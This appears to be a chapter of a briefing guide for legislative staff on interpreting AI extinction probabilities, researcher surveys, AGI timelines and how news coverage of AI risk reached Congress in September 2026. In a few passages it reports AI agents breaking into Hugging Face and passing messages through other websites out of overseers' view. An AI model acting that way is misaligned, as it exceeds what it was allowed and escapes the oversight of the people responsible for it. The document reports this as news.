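Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by combining the recorded failure rates of pumps and valves. No comparable record exists for AI more capable than humans, so a percentage for an AI catastrophe reflects how strongly one person believes it will happen, like the odds at which they would bet.

Some people still judge probabilities better than others. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about 70 of them, and researchers identify superforecasters by similar scoring. But this check needs many outcomes, and a good record of forecasting elections a year ahead is weak evidence that someone can forecast a single event decades away.

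Senator Ted Cruz repeated one of these judgments to a large audience on the talk show The View on 9 September 2026. He said he had asked Elon Musk on his podcast how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Musk had answered 10% to 20%. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dates the podcast to January and adds that Musk had spoken of the next five to ten years. But according to Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian, Cruz placed the podcast in the previous year.

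IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) traces Musk's range back to at least March 2025 and reports that he repeated it to The Economist in July 2026, this time for a "severe outcome". The range stayed the same for sixteen months while AI improved a great deal, and the event it referred to became vaguer. This makes the range look more like a settled attitude than a calculation that Musk updates.

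Other well-known figures also refer to different events and periods.

| Who | Chance | Of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | About 10% | AI contributes to human extinction | 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | AI causes human extinction | 10 years |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | More than 50% | Humanity loses control of AI | None given, but "on the current path" |
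| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | 0% | The end of the world | The year 2030 |

Hinton's figure comes from IBTimes UK, Hubinger's from IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, and Huang's from The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026). Hinton and Hubinger appear to agree, but their figures cover different periods. A 10% risk in each of three successive decades amounts to about 27% over 30 years. Huang, whose company sells most of the chips used for AI, rejects the danger of extinction altogether. But his 0% is for one year, and even Hinton might put the chance of extinction in 2030 alone close to zero.

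Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has stopped giving a single figure for AI risk. He told CNN in September that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) quotes him saying that he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy.

Invented numbers can illustrate his point. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% with strong safeguards and 40% without them, and that both futures are equally likely. The overall chance is 21%, which is of little use to a legislator. The difference between 2% and 40% is much more useful, because legislation could affect which future happens. A company can also use "it depends" to avoid answering, so a staffer who hears that should ask for both conditional figures.

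### Same profession, different questions

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the most widely quoted surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it got replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reused the question, reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. "The average researcher says 16%" and "the typical researcher says 5%" are therefore both defensible summaries, and a briefer should say whether they are using the mean or the median.

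The wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the mention of losing control is a better explanation for the higher median than a difference between the two groups.

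Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116, 69 years later, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the date for tasks had been 2060 in the survey a year earlier, so a year of news that included the release of ChatGPT moved the forecast by only 13 years.

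University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 coded answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%.

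Karanam presents this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, but both surveys can be right. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The UCL survey's figure for existential risk also depends on its categories, which the team created by reading the answers and sorting them by hand. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the three come to 8.4% at most, still a small minority. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers, but it doesn't show that 97% of them dismiss the danger.

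Interviews can give a different impression of expert opinion again. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews were about that subject, so a high count is to be expected.

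A Delphi study is a better design for ranking risks. Experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's replies between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts.

### Who answers the email

Critics of the AI Impacts survey object to both its questions and its respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited, so only about one in seven replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American society, declined because he thought many questions took the point of view of people who expect doom. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the email and suspected that junior people and those with strong opinions were more likely to answer. She also noted that AI Impacts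 had left out the conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to funding from the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that people should know whether most AI researchers consider the risk real, and that at least one survey should include the question. Her team had invited more people from more conferences in response to earlier criticism. As for bias, she had written a long piece on the arguments against expecting extinction.

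Only some of these criticisms affect the 5% figure. Dietterich complained that some questions told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything, but the extinction question did not include that assumption. Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part and regretted it, raised an objection that does affect the figure, which is that the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone.

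The low response rate is a harder problem, and inviting more people doesn't fix it. Half of those who replied gave 5% or more. If all the nonrespondents would have given less than 5%, the true share giving at least 5% would be about 7%. If they would all have given 5% or more, it would be 93%. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the survey where the true share falls between them. A briefing should therefore refer to "half of the researchers who answered" rather than "half of AI researchers".

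Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. The self-selected audience at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered nearly the same question before the speakers began, and the median reply was in the 40–60% band instead of 5%.

### How listeners take uncertainty

Many advisers leave out uncertainty because they fear losing trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a topic such as migration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others were told it might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was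 expressed in words.

This result should reassure a briefer who wants to give the range around a measurement such as METR's time horizon. It's less clear that it applies to Musk's 10–20%, because the experiments used official estimates of measured quantities. Musk's range looks like one of those estimates but isn't based on any measurement.

Readers can also misread words such as "unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested these words on readers in 24 countries, and in all 25 samples readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the official meaning.

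On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance of extinction is "very unlikely". If the same bias applies, a legislator who hears only those words will overestimate the probability the expert meant, and one who hears that further cyber attacks are "very likely" will underestimate it.

Most of this research used members of the public. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran experiments with national security professionals, who have more in common with a legislator's staff. Participants who received numerical probabilities instead of vague words were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. A briefer can therefore give a staffer numerical probabilities, but shouldn't expect much from asking for the staffer's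 own.

Telling people that experts contradict each other tends to reduce their trust or belief, whereas giving them an error range usually does no harm, according to Gustafson and Rice's 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty. Part of the reason may be that people supply their own explanation for the dispute. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) asked Americans why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts in seven fields. Those with little education or little knowledge of the topic mostly blamed incompetence. Those who thought they knew the topic well tended to suspect financial or ideological bias, and the most educated tended to point to the complexity of the world. A briefer who doesn't explain why experts disagree leaves the legislator to choose one of these explanations.

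Giving each side equal time can also mislead people about how divided experts are. Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. These participants were worse at distinguishing issues on which opinion was lopsided from those on which it was evenly split, even though they had the exact counts. A committee that invites one witness for and one against creates much the same conditions, and stating the true balance of opinion may not correct the false impression.

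For AI extinction risk, no exact count exists. A briefer can still start with what the experts agree on, then give the spread of opinion and explain why they differ:

Researchers from rival companies and countries agree that criminals are using AI for cyber attacks and that current safeguards have gaps. They disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. In the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers, half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or more. A small group of sceptics, most of them forecasters with good records, put it at about 0.1% by 2100. The estimates differ mainly because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

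The survey and the sceptics' estimate both date from 2023, so a briefer who has room should add the year.

### A forecast for 2050 and one for 2028

Forecasts of dates need the same care. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that equals people at nearly all mental work. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the adversarial collaboration, asked a standing panel of experts when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median of mid-2028 for the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

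The 2028 and 2050 forecasts are about different events, so it would be wrong to write, "Experts expect AGI some time between 2028 and 2050."

| | The panel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Condition | AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance | None stated |
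| Source of the date | The median of many experts' answers | One person's own median |

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. This figure is approximate because medians from a group don't combine exactly. Saying "The experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050" would therefore overstate their view. However, the Forecasting Research Institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

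Kokotajlo's date has moved several times. AI 2027, the scenario he co-wrote in 2025, depicted AI programming on its own in 2027. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he and his colleagues had later moved this to the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's own median then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the project's dates slightly earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, is a different event from AI programming on its own.

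Forecasters have good reason to revise their predictions as news arrives, but a predicted date like this needs to be reported with the date the forecast was made. Agreement between such forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Naam points out that several famous charts of rapid progress rely on the same METR data, so if the data are misleading, all the charts will be wrong. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shares much of Kokotajlo's concern but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50%, and complains that people who compare timelines are often talking about different things.

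A more accurate paragraph would be:

In spring 2026, the median expert on a large panel thought there was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance that, if it came, it would come by 2050. The panel used AGI to mean AI that outperforms top professionals in every job that is mainly non-physical. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than most, gave a 50% chance that by mid-2028 AI would do so much of the programming at a leading company that the company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. His team has since moved its forecasts earlier.

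Both forecasts could come true, because an AI system might replace programmers long before it could replace judges. But the forecasters probably still disagree about what automated programming would lead to. Kokotajlo expects it to speed up AI research so much that far more capable systems soon follow, and someone who expects AGI around 2050 presumably does not. A legislator learns more from understanding this disagreement than from hearing the two dates.

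### Joint statements and consensus reports

When no survey is reliable enough, briefers often cite a list of signatories instead. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

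The statement is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to outsiders, but poor evidence of how many experts share it, because nobody knows how many people saw it and declined to sign. LeCun did not sign. In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and other researchers set out their concerns in a joint paper. A paper is easier to assess than a single sentence because a critic can say which premise is wrong, but its authors also chose to take part, so it doesn't show how many experts agree with them either.

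Experiments suggest that telling people about a scientific consensus changes their estimate of how far scientists agree more than it changes their own beliefs. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments in which people learned how strongly scientists agreed about climate change, vaccines or genetically modified food. The message raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. Their own belief in the science rose by only 0.12, enough to move the same person to about the 55th. Scientists did agree on those subjects, but a briefer who claimed a similar consensus on extinction from AI would misinform the legislator, and the first sceptical witness would expose the mistake.

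Consensus reports have a different weakness. Their contributors include people who disagree about the size of the danger, so the group tends to agree on less. The *Singapore Consensus*, which came out of a meeting in May 2026, has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as government institutes and campaign groups. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". It is strong support for the claim that rival companies and countries want better tests and monitoring of AI agents, but nobody can fairly cite it for a probability of disaster or as support for a particular bill.

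### How much evidence is enough

A legislator may reply, "Come back when the experts agree." Some experts also want firmer evidence before governments act. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and others argued that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks, and that researchers did not yet have one. They asked for more research, more openness from companies, and advance plans for how governments would respond to particular evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published the same year, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters have no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so their percentages are guesses that look more precise than they are.

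Acting on a possibility can also do harm. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. The episode damaged trust in later vaccination programmes.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to the call for more evidence. They accept that evidence is essential, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially new or hard-to-measure ones. They add that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s. The paper proposes starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document, report and allow outside study.

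The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. Cigarette makers disputed harm that doctors could already count, which nobody can do for deaths from a loss of control of AI. The comparison fits better where companies hold the evidence themselves, as OpenAI did for weeks before outsiders knew what its agents were doing.

The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024. He and his colleagues state that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm and that the state needs to govern AI anyway. They count modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. They recommend transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and Casper and his colleagues want much the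 same things.

The dispute over probability may matter less than the dispute over what works, as a rough calculation shows. US agencies value a prevented death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. If the chance of that is 0.1%, as sceptics estimate, a law that reduced it by one-hundredth, to 0.099%, would be worth about $44 billion, even without counting anyone abroad. If the chance is 20%, the same proportional reduction would be worth nearly $9 trillion. A reporting rule that achieved this reduction and cost companies $1 billion would therefore be worth more than it cost at either probability.

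The weak point is the one-hundredth, which is invented. Anyone can make almost any law look worthwhile by assuming it slightly reduces an enormous loss, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations. A legislator should therefore press witnesses harder on how a law would reduce the danger than on whether the chance is 1% or 20%. The standard of evidence can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If nothing ever happens, a legislature can repeal a duty to report incidents, and it will have learned something in the meantime. A halt to all frontier training would do far more harm if it proved unnecessary, so it needs a much stronger case. Supporters of a halt reply that extinction, unlike other mistakes, could not be reversed.

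## How news coverage shapes what legislators have heard

Most legislators hear a figure such as Musk's 10–20% on television or from a colleague before anyone briefs them on what it means. News coverage also affects which legislators ask for a briefing. Researchers call this agenda-setting, the process that determines which issues get legislators' attention.

### How a story reaches an office

Most of the Finnish members of parliament whom Van Aelst (2018) studied used the news to learn about society and its problems. Many legislators also treat it as a sign of what voters care about. Walgrave and Soontjens surveyed almost 900 serving politicians in five countries, who rated direct contact with citizens and traditional news as the most useful guides to public opinion, well ahead of polls and social media.

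That ranking is odd, since a front page, unlike a poll, doesn't measure opinion. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) explains that coverage doesn't have to change what the public thinks to influence politicians, as long as politicians believe it does. For example, a senator who expects voters to ask about a story will prepare an answer whether or not they do.

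Some voters write in, and a staffer tells the member what the messages are about. Congressional offices don't publish counts by subject, so nobody outside can tell how many of the 81 million messages Congress receives each year follow a news story about AI. Campaign groups also ask supporters to write when their issue is in the news, so a large number of messages may reflect good organisation as much as wide concern.

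Legislators also hear about stories from their colleagues. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders sent other senators a letter that pointed them to a researcher's post on the social network X, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. A senator who never opens X could have learned of the post from the letter.

Legislators also respond to what the public is already discussing. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) analysed tweets from the 2013–14 Congress and found that its members were more likely to follow public discussion of an issue than to lead it.

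Statistics and public concern can also get politicians to read about a problem, so a briefer with a good statistic doesn't have to wait for news coverage. For *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, researchers emailed more than 6,000 Danish election candidates an invitation to open a report. The email highlighted, at random, statistics on a problem, public concern about it, rival parties' attention to it or news stories about it. Candidates opened the report most often when the email highlighted statistics (26.9%) or public concern (26.5%).

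### When coverage changes what politicians do

Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of whether the media set the political agenda. Almost half found a strong influence, four found a considerable one, three found a weak one, and four found hardly any. The studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. Those that found a strong influence had mostly counted speeches, press statements and other words, which Walgrave and Van Aelst call the symbolic agenda, while those that looked at laws and spending, the substantial agenda, found much less. One found no link between coverage and later budgets.

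Researchers published more than thirty further studies between 2005 and 2015. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Van Aelst, Belchior and colleagues (2020) conclude that the difference between words and policy holds across countries and periods. This is partly because a politician can comment on a story the same afternoon, whereas a law needs votes, drafting and money, and by the time those are in place reporters are usually covering something else.

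Coverage also seems to matter more when an issue is new, when people cannot observe it for themselves and when the news is bad. AI risk meets all three conditions. Hardly anyone outside a company, for example, can watch its agents misbehave. Stories also have more effect when they point to an obvious solution and when one body is clearly responsible for acting, but AI risk meets neither of these conditions well. In Congress, many committees share responsibility for AI and rarely act together, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

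Opposition parties react to the news more than governing parties do, because they can use bad news against the government. Parties also react more to stories about issues on which voters already trust them. Van Aelst and colleagues suggest that in such cases the coverage may only give the party a good moment to promote something it already wanted, rather than cause its interest. Much of this evidence comes from European parliaments, but the minority party in Congress has similar incentives.

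During election campaigns, the media have little or no influence on parties' agendas. Parties hold daily events and flood reporters with statements, so the media mostly follow the parties' agendas. In one Australian study, the parties generated almost 85% of campaign stories.

### Experiments with real news outlets

Most of these studies compare the timing of coverage with the timing of political attention, but both may respond to the same event. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, avoided this problem by picking publication dates at random. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets and asked groups of them to publish articles on agreed subjects on those dates. Any consistent difference between those dates and the others would then be due to the articles.

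The articles produced 13,166 extra Twitter posts on the broad policy area over the following week. King and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 62.7% "relative to a day's volume". The Harvard Gazette shortened it to a rise of more than 62% in discussion, which is easy to misread as the rise over the whole week. If 13,166 posts are 62.7% of a day's volume, a normal day has about 21,000 posts and a normal week about 147,000, so the weekly increase was about 9%. That is still a lot for articles in a few small outlets, but the experiment measured what the public wrote on Twitter, not what legislators did.

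Getting people to talk about a subject is also different from changing their minds about it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, run with the large German news site Focus Online, with about 15,000 participants in total. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see true or false versions of news about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equality. The version people saw strongly affected their beliefs about the facts but had almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

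If legislators respond to news as Germans did, a story about AI is more likely to leave them with a new fact, perhaps a wrong one, than with a new position on regulation. But they may respond differently, because Germans had heard about crime and the economy for years, whereas many legislators have no settled opinion about AI for a story to overcome.

### Four stories about AI

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes one definition of the problem and the remedies that go with it. The American debate about AI has four competing frames.

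| Frame | The problem | Remedies that follow | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Companies are building systems they may not be able to control | A pause, shutdown powers, compulsory tests | Sanders; some AI researchers |
| Race with China | A rival country could overtake the United States | Few rules at home, limits on chip exports | President Trump; House Speaker Mike Johnson |
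| Child safety | Chatbots harm young users | Age limits, duties on chatbot companies | Bereaved parents; Senators Hawley and Blumenthal |
| Present harms | AI is already involved in fraud, bias and job losses | Rules for particular uses, such as hiring | Civil-rights groups; some state legislators |

Presenting AI risk as a child-safety issue has the advantage of named victims. In September 2025, parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots testified to a Senate subcommittee. The next month, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. California also adopted a companion-chatbot law in October, though its legislators had begun work on it long before the hearing.

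Content analyses, which count what a sample of news stories covers, show that extinction has not usually dominated the news. In a Reuters Institute study of British coverage in 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund studied 5,846 English-language articles from the year centred on ChatGPT's launch. Attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, and the articles linked AI more closely with danger. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the risks reported in 27 countries into six categories. Risks to society came first, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. All three studies predate autumn 2026, when the balance may well have been different.

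The emphasis also varies with an outlet's politics. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of American reporting on facial recognition, which found that left-leaning outlets focused on the technology's risks, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about its abuse by authoritarian governments abroad. Two members of the same committee can therefore read about the same technology and come away with different concerns.

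Melanie Mitchell argued at the Munk Debate that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

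This is good evidence about what people worry about after reading headlines, but weaker evidence about legislatures, because survey respondents can be very concerned about two things at once, while committees have time for only a few hearings. Extinction stories could still crowd other AI issues off committee agendas, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon gave up his shares in the company, and that at least two people who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

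Members of Congress responded within a day. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. According to Hindustan Times, Ro Khanna proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked for urgent talks with China. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing. By the end of the week, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

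On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times. But *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that the companies' agreement did not extend to lawmakers. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, some Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

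Republican leaders replied by framing AI as a race with China. Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress hurried into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". The next day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing the same day. His list of topics included Chinese access to advanced chips, so he was using part of that framing to argue for action.

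Sanders had arranged his one-hour briefing for 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. No AI company was due to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Johnson wanted Congress to meet the companies' chief executives instead. Each politician had chosen speakers likely to support what he already thought, so when a legislator says "the experts told us", those experts may have been chosen for their views.

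The House met for only four days that week before its members left to campaign for six weeks. The Senate was still at work on 29 September, when Trump and technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes Johnson promising "steady hands at the wheel", though he did not commit to a bill.

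That day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill would have created an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and given it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he wanted a role for independent judges and a federal response to the growing number of state laws. He said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune.

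Democrats won control of Congress in November. Some had already described AI as a task for 2027. The select committee that Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed in September was still under discussion after the election. By early December, three months after Coxon's post, Congress had passed no law on frontier models.

### What the coverage changed, and what it didn't

The clearest change was that legislators paid more attention to AI. Luna and Khanna, who had little in common politically, both made proposals about it within a day of the post. Legislators also picked up the specialists' vocabulary. Cruz discussed the end of humanity on a daytime talk show, and members of both parties spoke of "kill switches" and AI "going rogue".

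The proposals are harder to credit to the coverage. Some, such as Luna's special session, look like direct responses, and LaCasse attributes the Cruz–Klobuchar talks largely to Coxon's resignation. But Sanders was already known for wanting a pause in AI development, and he probably used the story to promote that idea, as the research on parties would predict.

Agreement between the parties and federal law did not change to a comparable degree. Agenda-setting studies usually find this pattern, in which coverage produces much talk but little policy. Reporters also repeated several conflicting accounts of the danger. Walgrave and Van Aelst note that the media influence politics most when outlets concentrate on one issue, present it in the same way and continue to cover it. In September 2026 outlets concentrated on AI, but a reader could find Coxon described as a whistleblower in one story and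 as part of a liberal campaign in another.

The warnings did not persuade everyone who heard them. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee, partly because it meant the member's own staff would not have to learn about AI.

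One case cannot show how much of the reaction was due to the coverage. The Hugging Face break-in had been public since July, but Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about it only in the week of Coxon's post, which suggests that the post affected the timing. Other events could also explain the timing. OpenAI and the independent investigators had published the details only two weeks earlier, during the summer recess. In the same week as the post, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other websites to pass messages. Members were also about to return to Washington, with an election eight weeks away.

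It may not make sense to fully separate the break-in from the news about it, since hardly any legislators would have learned of it without the coverage. It is more useful to ask whether they would have responded differently if reporters had presented the same facts in another way. Answering that would require studying many incidents, or running an experiment like that of King and colleagues.

### How AI became a party issue

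Coverage that defines a problem in one party's terms can make it harder for the other party to act. Jacobson and colleagues studied how this happened with AI in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. In December 2021, following up on an earlier email experiment, they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and got replies from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed debates on four measures that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

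The survey found considerable agreement between the parties. Among respondents, 65% preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans picked the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about means, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. They also disagreed about particular uses. For example, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits.

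Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a split between the parties. The last column of the table applies them to September 2026, which their study does not cover.

| Trigger | Both parties supported | The parties split over | In September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Secret software in bail decisions (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination in insurance (Colorado, 2021) | Loss of control, or losing to China |
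| The policy tool | Telling job applicants that AI will assess their video interview (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) | Warner's safety board, or Cruz's judges |
| Who takes part | Academics (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil-rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) | Coxon's alleged links to liberal groups |
| The policy field | Schools and police together (Colorado, 2022) | Private insurance (Colorado, 2021) | AI safety, or national security |

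In Idaho, supporters of the bail bill first argued that software for assessing defendants could be racially biased. Some Republicans denied any such bias, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias and argued that the public should be able to see how it worked. The amended bill passed unanimously, though the facts about the software had not changed.

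A trade group for companies that sell bail insurance helped to draft the bill, because the software threatened their business by making it easier to release people without bail. Republicans may have supported the bill partly for that reason. A briefer who credits the bill's success entirely to the word "transparency" leaves out the trade group's role.

Two Colorado bills show how hard it is to isolate any one trigger. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on insurance, no academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won more Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the second bill covered schools and police instead of private companies, so its opponents had less reason to see it as an attack on business.

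The study has other limits. Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and it covers only four measures, all of which passed, so it leaves out bills that partisanship killed. All its evidence predates ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues think the chance for agreement has narrowed since then, as lobbying has become better organised and proposals more demanding.

The events of September 2026 partly fit that view. Luna and Hawley wanted action, so concern about losing control of AI was not yet confined to one party. But within days Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, had shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with non-profits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The accusation makes a Republican who repeats his warning look like an ally of the other side, whether or not the warning is sound. A briefer can avoid this problem by discussing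 the published incident reports without mentioning Coxon.

### Working with the story a legislator has seen

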